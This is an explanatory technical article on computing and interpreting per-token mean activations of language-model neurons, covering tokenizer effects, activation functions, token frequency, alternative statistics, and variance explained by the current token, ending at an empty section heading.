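# Averaging neuron activations by token: method, context effects and token frequency

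## Neurons, vocabulary items and their occurrences

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, small functions that output one number at every position in the text. GPT-2 medium, which is tiny by today's standards, has 98,304 neurons (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*). Training sets the neurons' weights, and no engineer decides what each neuron should respond to, so anyone who wants to know what a particular neuron does has to work it out afterwards.

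A quick way to start studying a neuron is to group its outputs by token. This involves running the model over a large corpus, averaging the neuron's output over all occurrences of each token (the token mean), and listing the tokens with the highest means. If the list begins " Tokyo", " Osaka", " Kyoto", the neuron may be a detector of Japanese cities. But the list also depends on what counts as a token, whether the neuron can output negative numbers, how much the surrounding text changes its output, and how often each token appeared in the corpus.

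### From text to vocabulary items

A tokenizer cuts text into pieces before a model receives it. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) defines a tokenizer as a vocabulary, which is a finite list of strings, and a function that turns any text into a sequence of entries from that list. Each entry is a vocabulary item. Vocabularies have grown over the years. Llama 2 had 32,000 items, Llama 3 has 128,000 and Qwen 2.5 has 152,000 (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2025, *FR-Spec*).

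Most tokenizers build their vocabulary with byte pair encoding or a variant of it. The algorithm starts with single characters or bytes, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a training corpus, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new item, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. For example, "t" and "h" might merge early into "th", then "th" and "e" into "the". Strings that are common in the training corpus end up as single items, while a rare surname stays split into three or four pieces.

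The same word can correspond to several vocabulary items, depending on spaces and capital letters. Before merging, the tokenizer divides the text into chunks that merges may not cross, usually attaching each space to the word that follows it. The word "on" in the middle of a sentence therefore becomes the item " on", with the space included, while "on" straight after a bracket or quotation mark becomes "on". Capitalization adds two more items, " On" and "On". The tokenizer treats all four as unrelated and gives each its own number, so the model has to learn from text that they are related.

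This is normal for common words. Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, looked up the 10,000 most frequent English words in cl100k, a vocabulary that OpenAI published in 2022. It stores 3,784 of them whole, in 4.2 forms each on average, and 771 in all six possible forms (lower case, title case and capitals, each with and without the space). *The Languini Kitchen* (2023) found similar duplication with a different tokenizer trainer. In a vocabulary of 32,768 items, 8,160 duplicate another item if one ignores case, spaces and punctuation.

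The forms of a word can even differ in their number of pieces. Land and Meister count 5,178 words that cl100k keeps whole in one form and splits in the other. For example, " together" is one item with a space in front, but without the space it is split into "to" and "gether". A table of a neuron's activity by vocabulary item therefore spreads "together" over several rows, and one of those rows, "to", also includes occurrences of the preposition.

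Tokenizers also differ in how they treat the first word of a text. GPT-2's tokenizer treats it as having no space before it, whereas the one that Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) describe in *GPT-NeoX-20B* treats it as if it followed a space, like any other word. The same first word can therefore be encoded differently in the two models.

The literature uses "token" both for an item in the vocabulary, as in "a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens", and for an occurrence of an item in text, as in "a corpus of a billion tokens". In the cl100k tokenizer, the line "to be or not to be" contains six occurrences but only five items, because " be" occurs twice. The two instances of "to" are different items, because only the second has a space in front of it. A neuron outputs one number per occurrence, and its average for an item is taken over however many times that item occurs in the corpus.

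### What a neuron computes

The model first replaces each occurrence with its item's embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of learned numbers. It then keeps one running vector per position, which researchers call the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately and contains the neurons.

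Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the vector that reaches the MLP at some position, after a rescaling step called layer normalization. In a GPT-2 style model, a single neuron computes

$$a = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b)$$

and then adds the vector $a\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream at that position. The input weight vector $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}$ picks out a direction: the more $\mathbf{x}$ points that way, the larger the dot product. The bias $b$ shifts the result up or down, which in effect sets how strong a match the neuron needs. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ bends the outcome, usually so that poor matches come out near zero. The output weight vector $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ is the fixed direction in which the neuron pushes later computation, and the activation $a$ says how hard it pushes.

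The simplest choice of $\sigma$ is the ReLU, $\max(z, 0)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. GPT-2 instead uses the GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* as $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The two are nearly equal for large positive inputs; at $z = 2$ the ReLU gives 2 and the GELU gives 1.95. As $z$ decreases below zero, the GELU falls to about −0.17 near $z = -0.75$, then rises back towards zero, reaching −0.004 at $z = -3$.

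Even a dip of 0.17 can change the order of a list of averages. Suppose that a neuron outputs 5 at one occurrence in a hundred of some item and −0.1 at the other ninety-nine. Its average for that item is −0.049. For a second item, the input is always around −4, so the neuron is off and its average is practically zero. The second item therefore ranks above the first, although only the first ever makes the neuron fire. With a ReLU, the averages would be 0.05 and 0, and the first item would rank higher. Some real neurons behave similarly. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that recur across GPT-2 models that other researchers had trained from different random starting points. These neurons typically have a large negative bias, sit below zero most of the time and occasionally go very high.

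Many newer models, Llama, OLMo and Gemma among them, use gated neurons, which have two input weight vectors. The version called SwiGLU, in the notation of Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, computes

$$a = \text{Swish}(\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}} \cdot \mathbf{x}) \times (\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}} \cdot \mathbf{x}), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Gemma's variant, GEGLU, uses GELU in place of Swish. (Papers disagree about which of the two vectors to call the "gate"; *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) has them the other way round.) Swish is another smooth relative of the ReLU, but the second factor can be arbitrarily negative. With Swish, if the gate product is 2 and the other product is −3, the activation is about −5.3. If they are −2 and −3, it is about 0.7. Each factor can have either sign, and the four combinations can correspond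 to different behaviour. Large positive and large negative activations cancel when averaged, so a gated neuron that outputs 5 at half of an item's occurrences and −5 at the other half has the same average as one that outputs 0 at every occurrence.

Some of the evidence about averages by token comes from sparse autoencoder features rather than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors by adding up directions from a large learned set, using only a few at each position. Each direction is a feature, and its activation at a position is how much of it the rebuilt vector contains.

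### How context reaches a neuron

The MLP processes each position separately, so a neuron's formula does not include the neighbouring words. The rest of the text can affect the neuron only through information that attention has already added to $\mathbf{x}$.

An attention layer consists of several heads that run side by side. At each position a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, it compares the query at $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

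$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_{j \le i}\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \mathbf{o}_i = \mathbf{W}_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j.$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. $\mathbf{W}_O$ maps the result back to the dimension of the residual stream, and the model adds it to the stream. Later positions get no weight, so a word's vector can include information from earlier words but not later ones.

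For example, the embedding of the item " bank" might contribute 0.5 to the dot product of a GELU neuron whose bias is −1. In a text about a river, attention might add a vector that contributes another 2, giving a total of 1.5 and an activation of 1.40. In a text about savings, the added vector might contribute −1, giving a total of −1.5 and an activation of −0.10. (The numbers are invented, and layer normalization would complicate the sum.) The neuron is on in one text and off in the other, although the item and the weights are the same.

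In GPT-2, this happens before the first neuron computes anything, because each layer runs attention first and then passes the updated vector to the MLP. Llama also runs attention and the MLP in sequence, as *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) notes. Even without attention, the vectors would differ between occurrences in GPT-2, because it adds a position embedding to each token embedding at the start. The input for " bank" at position 3 is therefore slightly different from the input for " bank" at position 300.

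Pythia, a family of open models that researchers often use for this kind of work, is an exception. It follows the GPT-NeoX design, in which attention and MLP both take the same incoming vector and the layer adds up the results:

$$\mathbf{x} + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}_1(\mathbf{x})) + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}_2(\mathbf{x})).$$

Black and colleagues chose this layout for speed. Position enters only inside the attention computation, so it doesn't affect the input to Pythia's first-layer MLP either. That MLP therefore depends only on the current token, as *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) points out, and a first-layer neuron has the same activation at every occurrence of an item. From the second layer on, activations in Pythia can vary with context, as they do in other models.

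The first context a token receives tends to come from nearby tokens. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* measured the share of attention that goes to the preceding five tokens and found it highest in the early layers. Some of this attention combines the pieces of split words. In one Pythia model, a head in layer 2 carries information from the earlier pieces of a split word to its last piece, so a neuron at "gether" can respond to the whole word "together" rather than only the fragment.

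How much this matters varies a lot between neurons. Among the neurons that recur across copies of GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues found that the most common type is on roughly when the current token is one particular word or word piece, and off otherwise. These neurons are mostly in the first two layers. But they also found a neuron that is on roughly when the *previous* token contains a comma. For that neuron, the current vocabulary item matters only to the extent that some items follow commas more often than others, but averaging by item will still produce a ranked list.

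### How unevenly items occur

The last thing an average depends on is how many occurrences go into it, and corpora hand these out very unequally. Zipf's law, as Linders and Louwerse (2022) state it in *Zipf's law revisited*, relates the frequency $f$ of a word type to its rank $r$ in the list of words ordered from most to least frequent:

$$f = \frac{C}{r^{\alpha}}$$

with a constant $C$ and an exponent $\alpha$ that is close to 1 for ordinary text. With $\alpha = 1$ the second most frequent word occurs half as often as the first, and the hundredth a hundredth as often.

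The law describes word frequencies, but the frequencies of vocabulary items follow a similar pattern. *Pragmatic Constraint on Distributional Semantics* (2022) compared three tokenization algorithms on Wikipedia text and found Zipf-like curves for all of them, up to some limit on vocabulary size. The ideal law with $\alpha = 1$ implies the following for a vocabulary of 50,000 items and a corpus of one million tokens.

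| Rank of item | Expected occurrences | Share of the corpus covered by this item and all more frequent ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87,742 | 8.8% |
| 10 | 8,774 | 25.7% |
| 100 | 877 | 45.5% |
| 1,000 | 88 | 65.7% |
| 10,000 | 9 | 85.9% |
| 50,000 | 2 | 100% |

The 1,000 most frequent items, 2% of the vocabulary, make up two thirds of the text. More than 41,000 of the 50,000 items have an expected count below ten.

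Real vocabularies can be even more uneven. Zhao and colleagues ran Llama 3's tokenizer over a billion tokens of SlimPajama, a large public training corpus, and found that a quarter of the items account for 95% of all occurrences. Under the ideal law, that quarter would account for about 89%. The other 96,000 or so items average roughly 500 occurrences each, compared with nearly 30,000 for the frequent quarter, and counts vary widely even among these rarer items.

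A bigger vocabulary makes the imbalance worse. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Chung and Kim (2025) trained tokenizers with between 24,000 and 196,000 items. The smallest vocabulary already stored nearly all of the 2,500 most frequent English words as single items, and those words make up about three quarters of all words in both corpora they examined. The items added in larger vocabularies were mostly rare.

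Many rare vocabulary items are junk, such as fragments of code, odd surnames, and strings in scripts the corpus hardly contains. Familiar words also appear among them because each spelling variant has its own row. Land and Meister point out that the less usual form of a common word can be as scarce in training as a rare string.

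## Averaging a neuron's activation over the occurrences of a token

Researchers ranked words by a neuron's activation before GPT-2 existed. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) includes top-ten word lists for neurons in an English–French translation model. One list contains nine month names and "presidential". Another begins with "no", "not" and "nothing" but ends with "whether" and "appeal". Words can be ranked by several different statistics, and whether a stray word like "presidential" makes the list depends on which one is used.

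### The token mean and how to compute it

Take a corpus of $N$ occurrences. Let $t_i$ be the vocabulary item at position $i$, $a_i$ the neuron's activation there, and $n_v$ the number of times item $v$ occurs. The neuron's token mean for $v$ is

$$m_v = \frac{S_v}{n_v}, \qquad S_v = \sum_{i:\,t_i = v} a_i.$$

The neuron's token profile is the list of these means for all items in the corpus. An item that never occurs has no mean. If a program fills in zero for it, the item will rank above every item with a negative mean.

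The activations behind a token mean vary with context, but nobody has to store them all to compute it. For GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, one million tokens of text produce 307 billion activations, one for each of its 307,200 neurons at each position. Running totals are enough:

1. Set up a count for each item, and two sums for each pair of neuron and item. Start them all at zero.
2. Run the model on the next stretch of text.
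3. At each position, add 1 to the current item's count. For each neuron, add the activation to the item's first sum, $S_v$, and the squared activation to its second sum, $Q_v$.
4. At the end of the corpus, compute the mean $m_v = S_v / n_v$ and the variance $s_v^2 = Q_v / n_v - m_v^2$.

The count for each token is the same for every neuron, so it needs to be stored only once. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 items, the sums for GPT-2 XL take up about 31 billion cells, however long the corpus is. Storing every activation would take more cells than this for any corpus of more than 100,000 tokens. Processing one layer at a time further reduces the storage needed at any one time. Several machines can also process different parts of the corpus and add up their totals at the end.

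The sum of squares shows how much the activations for an item vary, and is used later to calculate standard errors and the variance explained by the token. The means can be calculated without it, but keeping it takes little extra computation or memory.

The sums need more precision than the activations. Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani (2023), in *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models*, describe an open-source toolkit that can save activations as 16-bit numbers, which at least halves the storage. That is precise enough for single values but not for a running sum. Between 512 and 1,024, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are 0.5 apart, so adding 0.2 to 512 gives 512 again. If a neuron outputs 0.2 at each of 50,000 occurrences, the sum stops at 512 instead of reaching 10,000, and the mean comes out as 0.01. The variance formula can fail even in 32 bits. If the activations are around 100 and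 vary by 0.01, the two terms in the subtraction agree to about eight digits, and 32-bit numbers hold only about seven. Computing the sums in 64 bits avoids both problems in practice.

### Firing rate, maximum, median and centred mean

Very different behaviour can produce the same token mean. Here are three invented items for one neuron:

| Neuron's output at the item | Mean | Standard deviation | Firing rate | Maximum | Median |
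|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 at every occurrence | 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.25 at 40% of occurrences, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 40% | 1.25 | 0 |
| 10 at 5% of occurrences, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 2.18 | 5% | 10 | 0 |

The third item could be " stop", for a neuron that responds to it only after "don't" or "won't". The mean does not show this dependence on the preceding word, but the standard deviation hints at it.

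The firing rate is the fraction of an item's occurrences at which the activation is above some cut-off. It takes one extra counter per neuron and item, and it separates the three items in the table. However, it does not measure how strongly the neuron fires. If the cut-off is zero, a neuron that outputs 0.001 at every occurrence has a firing rate of 100%. Zero is a natural cut-off for a ReLU neuron, which often outputs exactly zero. A GELU neuron almost never does, so the analyst has to choose a cut-off, and that choice can change the ranking.

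The maximum picks up rare but strong responses, such as the one to " stop", but it reflects only one occurrence. It also tends to be higher for frequent items, because an item with 50,000 occurrences has more chances of an extreme value than an item with 50. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that the highest activations of neurons in image networks account for only a very small percentage of their causal effect, and that the inputs behind lower activations are often very different. The percentage may differ in language models, but a list of maxima still leaves out the lower activations.

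The median has the opposite problem, because it ignores anything that happens at fewer than half of an item's occurrences. Many neurons are off most of the time, so their medians are close to zero for nearly every item and ranking items by median means little. Computing the median also requires storing either the activations or a histogram for each item, because running sums aren't enough.

A centred mean is the token mean minus the neuron's overall mean $\bar{a}$. Centring subtracts the same number from all of a neuron's token means, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it can change how neurons compare on the same token. Suppose one neuron outputs 3 at every position in the corpus, while another outputs 2 at " Tokyo" and 0 elsewhere. The first neuron has the higher token mean for " Tokyo", but after centring it scores 0 and the second scores almost 2.

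*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), a study of an older language model, involved similar choices. For each of 100 words, the researchers picked the 10 to 450 most relevant neurons, once by absolute activation and once by relative activation. They used groups of neurons because their earlier experiments suggested that single neurons do not encode words.

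Centring hides the neuron's actual level. A centred mean of −0.3 could belong to a neuron that is off at this item, or to one that is on but less so than usual. It also depends on the rest of the corpus. Writing $f_v = n_v / N$ for an item's frequency,

$$\bar{a} = \sum_v f_v\, m_v,$$

so frequent items largely determine the overall mean. If someone switches to a corpus with more code and fewer articles, the centred mean for " Tokyo" can change even when the neuron responds to " Tokyo" exactly as before.

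None of these prevents positive and negative activations from cancelling in gated neurons. Separating the occurrences by sign before averaging avoids this. The tool by Gerstner and Schütze shows text examples for each of the four combinations of signs and how often each occurs. The same split works for token means if one keeps a separate count and sum for each combination.

### How strongly a neuron responds and where its activity falls

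Suppose a neuron has a token mean of 0.2 for "the", which occurs 50,000 times in a corpus of one million tokens, and a token mean of 6 for " Tokyo", which occurs 50 times. Its activation is zero on every other token. Which of the two tokens does the neuron represent?

| | "the" | " Tokyo" |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences | 50,000 | 50 |
| Token mean | 0.2 | 6 |
| Summed activation | 10,000 | 300 |
| Activation share | 97.1% | 2.9% |

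By token mean, " Tokyo" leads by a factor of 30. By summed activation "the" leads by a factor of 33, because it occurs a thousand times as often. The last row gives the activation share, which is the fraction of the neuron's total activation that falls on the item:

$$q_v = \frac{S_v}{\sum_u S_u} = \frac{f_v\, m_v}{\bar{a}}.$$

The token mean better predicts the neuron's activation at the next " Tokyo", while the activation share better predicts which token is present when the neuron is active. Someone who looks only at the token profile will conclude that this is a neuron for " Tokyo", even though almost all the tokens in a random sample of its active positions would be "the".

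The two measures differ only because of token frequency. Dividing a token's share of the activity by its frequency gives its mean activation relative to the overall mean, $q_v / f_v = m_v / \bar{a}$. " Tokyo" makes up 0.005% of the corpus but 2.9% of the activity, a ratio of 583, while the ratio for "the" is 19.

Token means and activation shares together are not enough to determine what the neuron does. The mean of 0.2 for "the" could come from an activation of 0.2 at every occurrence, in which case the neuron activates strongly only at " Tokyo". It could also come from an activation of 20 at 1% of occurrences and 0 at the rest. The neuron would then have 500 very strong activations at "the" and 50 weaker ones at " Tokyo", and calling it a " Tokyo" neuron would be a mistake. Both measures are identical in the two cases, but the standard deviation for "the" is 0 in the first and about 2 in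 the second.

### Token entropy in TopK Language Models

In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which all layers but the last two keep only the 64 largest values at each position and set the others to zero. They wanted units as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoder features, without training a second network. Their "neurons" are the individual numbers in the residual stream (the hidden state) rather than neurons inside an MLP, but averaging by token works the same way for both.

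To measure how selective a unit is, they define its token entropy. In the notation used above, the printed formulas are

$$\mu_v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i:\,t_i = v} a_i, \qquad p_v = \frac{\mu_v}{\sum_u \mu_u}, \qquad H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

Takahashi and colleagues describe $\mu_v$ as the unit's mean response to the token. But they define $N$ as the number of tokens in the whole corpus, so $\mu_v$ is $S_v / N$ rather than $S_v / n_v$. In the example above, it would be 0.01 for "the" and 0.0003 for " Tokyo", instead of 0.2 and 6. Normalizing in the second formula cancels $N$, so $p_v$ is the activation share. As printed, token entropy measures how widely a unit's activity is spread over the items, with each item counted as often as it occurs.

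This changes what a high score means. Entropy is zero if all the activity falls on one item, and it reaches its maximum, $\log |V|$ for a vocabulary of $|V|$ items, if every item has the same share. Takahashi and colleagues treat a score near this maximum as a sign that a unit is generic. The most generic unit has the same activation $c$ at every position. Its sum for each item is $c\,n_v$, so its shares equal the token frequencies. Its score is therefore the entropy of the token frequency distribution, which is well below $\log |V|$ because token frequencies are so uneven. A unit reaches the maximum only if its mean activation for each token is inversely proportional to that token's frequency. It would have to respond a thousand times as strongly to " Tokyo" as to "the", so it would be a specialist in rare tokens.

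Their vocabulary has 32,000 items. If the items followed Zipf's law exactly, with an exponent of 1, the constant unit would score 7.3 with natural logarithms, and the maximum possible score would be 10.4. With base-2 logarithms, the figures would be 10.5 and 15.0. Real text will give somewhat different numbers.

For 24-layer models, Takahashi and colleagues report token entropy averaged over the units in each layer. In a standard transformer, it is about 9.3 to 9.5 in the earliest layers, drops sharply around layers 5 to 7, and rises to between 8 and 9 near the output. In the TopK models, it stays between 6 and 7 until it jumps in the last two layers, where the TopK rule no longer applies. They don't state the base of the logarithm, though they use base 2 for a second entropy measure. With base 2, all these values are below the constant unit's 10.5, and the early layers of the standard model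 look fairly generic. With natural logarithms, those early layers would be about 2 above the constant unit's value, so their activity would lean heavily towards rare tokens. That seems unlikely, and it would make other explanations, such as a division by $n_v$ in the actual program, more plausible. The paper names no code repository where one could check this.

The gap between the two kinds of model is still informative, because sparsity alone would not produce it. If a unit were silent at a random 97% of positions, its shares over a large corpus would still match the token frequencies. The lower scores of the TopK units therefore suggest that their activity depends more on the token. The scores don't show that the tokens are interesting, because a unit that fires only on "the", " of" and commas also has a low token entropy.

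Negative activations are a bigger problem for the formula. The hidden state of a standard transformer contains both positive and negative numbers. Suppose a unit's sums are 10,000 for "the", 300 for " Tokyo" and −9,000 for " of". The total is 1,300, so the "shares" are 7.7, 0.23 and −6.9, and the last one has no real logarithm. A program has to remove the minus signs, and the result depends on how it does so. If the unit outputs 5 for half of an item's occurrences and −5 for the other half, its mean is 5 if one takes absolute values first, 2.5 if one first replaces negative activations with zero, and 0 if one averages first. Takahashi and colleagues don't say which method they used, although the scores of their standard model depend on it.

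Dividing by $n_v$ would give the constant unit the maximum score, as intended, but it would create a different weakness. Consider a unit that outputs 6 at " Tokyo" and 0.2 at each of the other 31,999 items. After normalization " Tokyo" gets less than 0.1% of the total, and the entropy is close to the maximum, despite a response to " Tokyo" that is 30 times as strong as any other. An alternative is to compare the activation shares with the token frequencies directly:

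$$D = \sum_v q_v \log \frac{q_v}{f_v}.$$

This measure is zero for a neuron with constant activation and grows as the neuron's activity departs from the token frequencies. It still requires non-negative activations and gives little weight to a strong response on a very rare token.

### OpenAI's token lists for GPT-2 XL

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations of what neurons in GPT-2 XL respond to. They also released a file for each neuron that lists the tokens with the highest average activations, along with the averages. This may be the largest public set of token profiles, though it includes only the top of each profile. The project's README describes the format, and Ecosyste.ms keeps a copy of it.

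The team built baselines from such averages. One, described in the course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), was a lookup table that predicts a neuron's activation from the current token alone, using the neuron's mean activation for that token. For another, GPT-4 wrote an explanation from the table's top entries. If a normal explanation predicts a neuron's activations much better than the lookup table does, the neuron probably depends on context. According to the credits in Bills and colleagues, Dan Mossing found many of the less obvious neurons, including some that respond to similes, by comparing them with token baselines.

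The README doesn't mention a minimum number of occurrences for a token to enter a list, or any counts next to the averages. Someone who finds an odd string at the top of a list therefore has no documented way to tell how many occurrences its average is based on.

OpenAI also released token lists computed without a corpus. The team scaled each token's embedding by the learned weights of the layer normalization and took its dot product with the neuron's input weights. Every token gets a score this way, however rare it is. But the score leaves out everything that attention and earlier layers add to the embedding, so it is more informative for neurons in the first layers than for those in later layers. If a token ranks high by average activation but low by this score, its high average may come from context or from a handful of unusual occurrences.

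In August 2023 the team reported a bug in the data. They had run the GPT-2 models with a faster version of GELU than the original, which changed the activations slightly. For GPT-2 small, the median error was 0.009, and one activation in a thousand was off by more than 0.17. Errors of this size hardly matter for an item with an average of 2, but they could reorder items whose averages are close to zero. The README doesn't give error figures for GPT-2 XL.

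### Top words in NeuroX

The NeuroX toolkit's `get_top_words` function ranks words for a neuron by a different number. It works with whole words rather than vocabulary items. When a tokenizer has split a word, NeuroX first combines the activations of the pieces into one value, which the user can set to the first piece's activation, the last piece's or the average. The neurons are often dimensions of a layer's output, as in the TopK models, so their activations can be positive or negative.

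NeuroX's source code shows the calculation. The function computes the neuron's mean $\bar{a}$ and standard deviation $s$ over the whole corpus, and then gives each word the score

$$z_v = \frac{1}{n_v} \sum_{i:\,t_i = v} \left| \frac{a_i - \bar{a}}{s} \right|.$$

It divides all scores by the highest one, so the top word gets 1, and by default drops words that score 0.1 or less. The user can change this cut-off or ask for a fixed number of words. The cut-off does not depend on how often a word occurs. A word that appears once can rank first, and if its activation is extreme enough, dividing by the highest score can push all the other words below 0.1.

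NeuroX's documentation describes `get_top_words` as extracting the words that account for the most variance in the neuron's activation. A word's contribution to the variance depends on its squared distance from the mean and on how often it occurs, but the function neither squares the distances nor multiplies by the count. If the neuron in the "the" and " Tokyo" example outputs exactly 0.2 at every "the" and 6 at every " Tokyo", the two words contribute 48.7% and 48.6% of the variance, respectively. `get_top_words` gives " Tokyo" a score of 1 and "the" a score of 0.03, so with the default settings it returns only " Tokyo".

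The function takes absolute values before averaging, so activations of 5 and −5 don't cancel. This is useful for units with signed outputs, but it loses the sign. Words at which the neuron is far below its average look the same in the list as words at which it is far above, and the documentation calls both "top activating words". Telling them apart requires going back to the activations.

Dalvi and colleagues print some of the lists that NeuroX produces. For a neuron that they associate with places, the top five words are "Minneapolis", "Polonnaruwa", "Mwangura", "Anuradhapura" and "Kobe". The list for an organization neuron includes "Horobets" and "GSPC". The list for a year neuron has "1897", "1918", "1901" and "1920", followed by "Alam". Many of these words are rare in ordinary English text, and the lists do not include occurrence counts.

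## How much of a neuron's activity the current token accounts for

A list of top tokens doesn't show how well the current token predicts the neuron's activation. The neuron for "the" and " Tokyo" had the same profile whether it output 0.2 at every "the" or 20 at one "the" in a hundred, but the current token predicts the activation exactly only in the first case. The fraction of the neuron's variance explained by the current token measures this difference.

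### Variance between items and within items

A neuron's activations vary partly because its token means differ from item to item, and partly because its activation at the same item differs from occurrence to occurrence. The law of total variance separates the two. With $f_v$ for an item's frequency, $m_v$ for its token mean, $s_v^2$ for the variance of the activations at that item and $\bar{a}$ for the overall mean, the total variance is

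$$s^2 = \underbrace{\sum_v f_v\,(m_v - \bar{a})^2}_{\text{between items}} + \underbrace{\sum_v f_v\, s_v^2}_{\text{within items}}.$$

The variance explained by the token is the share of the first part:

$$R = \frac{\sum_v f_v\,(m_v - \bar{a})^2}{s^2} = 1 - \frac{\sum_v f_v\, s_v^2}{s^2}.$$

The counts, sums and sums of squares that give the token means are enough to compute $R$. If the example neuron outputs 0.2 at every "the" and 6 at every " Tokyo", $R$ is 100%. If it outputs 20 at 1% of the occurrences of "the" and zero at the rest, $R$ is 1.8%. For a first-layer neuron in Pythia, $R$ is always 100%, because the neuron's activity depends only on the current token.

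$R$ also measures how well a lookup table of token means predicts the activations. Among predictors that use only the current token, the table has the smallest squared error on the same data, because the mean of a set of numbers minimizes the average squared distance to them. Its remaining error is the within-item part, so $R$ is the fraction by which the table reduces squared error compared with predicting $\bar{a}$ everywhere. $R$ also equals the squared correlation between the table's predictions and the true activations, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 25% of the variance.

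This way of describing neurons is older than GPT-2. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, applied it to a recurrent network that translates English into Spanish. For the neurons they ranked as most important, they computed how much variance the current word explains, and how much its position in the sentence explains. Five of them show the range:

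| Neuron | Variance explained by the word | Variance explained by the position |
|---|---|---|
| 228 | 96% | 0.38% |
| 260 | 94% | 0.71% |
| 124 | 48% | 77% |
| 464 | 10% | 92% |
| 49 | 6.1% | 11% |

The two figures for neuron 124 add up to 125%. The total can exceed 100% because words and positions are related, so both columns include some of the same variance. For example, some words mostly start sentences, and full stops end them. A neuron that responded only to position would still have an $R$ above zero for the word, so a high $R$ shows that the token predicts the activation but not that it causes it.

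The choice of neurons also affected the result. Bau and colleagues ranked neurons by their highest correlation with any single neuron in another translation model. The current word explained more than 80% of the variance in three of the top ten. When they instead ranked neurons by how well all of another model's neurons together could predict them, the word explained that much in seven of the top ten. They took this as a sign that networks often spread information about the current word over several neurons.

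### The score of unrelated data

On a finite corpus, $R$ is positive even for a neuron whose activation doesn't depend on the current token. This is clearest for an item that occurs only once. Its token mean equals its single activation, so its within-item variance is zero and the lookup table reproduces the activation exactly.

To see how much this adds up to, suppose that someone shuffles the activations randomly over the $N$ positions of a corpus with $K$ different items. Write $\hat\sigma^2$ for the sum of squared deviations from $\bar{a}$, divided by $N-1$. The mean of $n_v$ randomly drawn activations then has an expected squared distance from $\bar{a}$ of

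$$\hat\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_v} - \frac{1}{N}\right).$$

Multiplying by $n_v$ gives the item's expected contribution to the between-item sum of squares, $\hat\sigma^2(1 - n_v/N)$. Over all $K$ items, the contributions add up to $\hat\sigma^2(K-1)$. The total sum of squares is $\hat\sigma^2(N-1)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{K-1}{N-1}.$$

With 20,000 items in 100,000 occurrences, the chance level is 0.20, so finding that the token explains 20% of a neuron's variance in such a corpus is no evidence that the neuron's activity depends on the token. The formula holds for any distribution of activations, and each item contributes nearly the same amount whether it occurs once or a thousand times. Most of the chance level therefore comes from rare items, which make up most of the vocabulary. The simplest way to lower it is to use more text. In a corpus of 100 million tokens that contains all 50,257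 items of GPT-2's vocabulary, the chance level is only 0.05%.

When more text isn't available, an adjusted estimate subtracts what chance would contribute:

$$R_{\text{adj}} = 1 - (1 - R)\,\frac{N-1}{N-K}.$$

In the example with 20,000 items, a raw score of 0.20 becomes 0 and a raw score of 0.36 becomes 0.20. The adjustment assumes that the neuron is equally noisy at every item. If it is noisier at rare items than at common ones, the adjusted score is still too high.

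The alternative is to fill the lookup table from one part of the corpus and score it on another. With $\hat{m}_v$ and $\hat{a}$ for the token means and overall mean from the first part, the held-out score is

$$R_{\text{test}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{test}} (a_i - \hat{m}_{t_i})^2}{\sum_{i \in \text{test}} (a_i - \hat{a})^2}.$$

For an item that is missing from the first part, the table can use $\hat{a}$ instead. Accidental patterns no longer raise the score, and noisy token means now lower it. If an item occurred once in the first part, its expected squared error is twice the item's variance, because the prediction is as noisy as the activation it is compared with. A neuron unrelated to the token will therefore usually score below zero.

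The split should keep each document whole. Suppose all occurrences of a rare surname are in one long article, and a neuron is active throughout the article because of its topic. If the article is divided evenly between the two sides of the split, the surname's token mean predicts the held-out activations well, although the neuron may not respond to the surname at all. The adjusted estimate has the same problem because its formula treats neighbouring positions as independent.

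### Yes/no tests and unigram neurons

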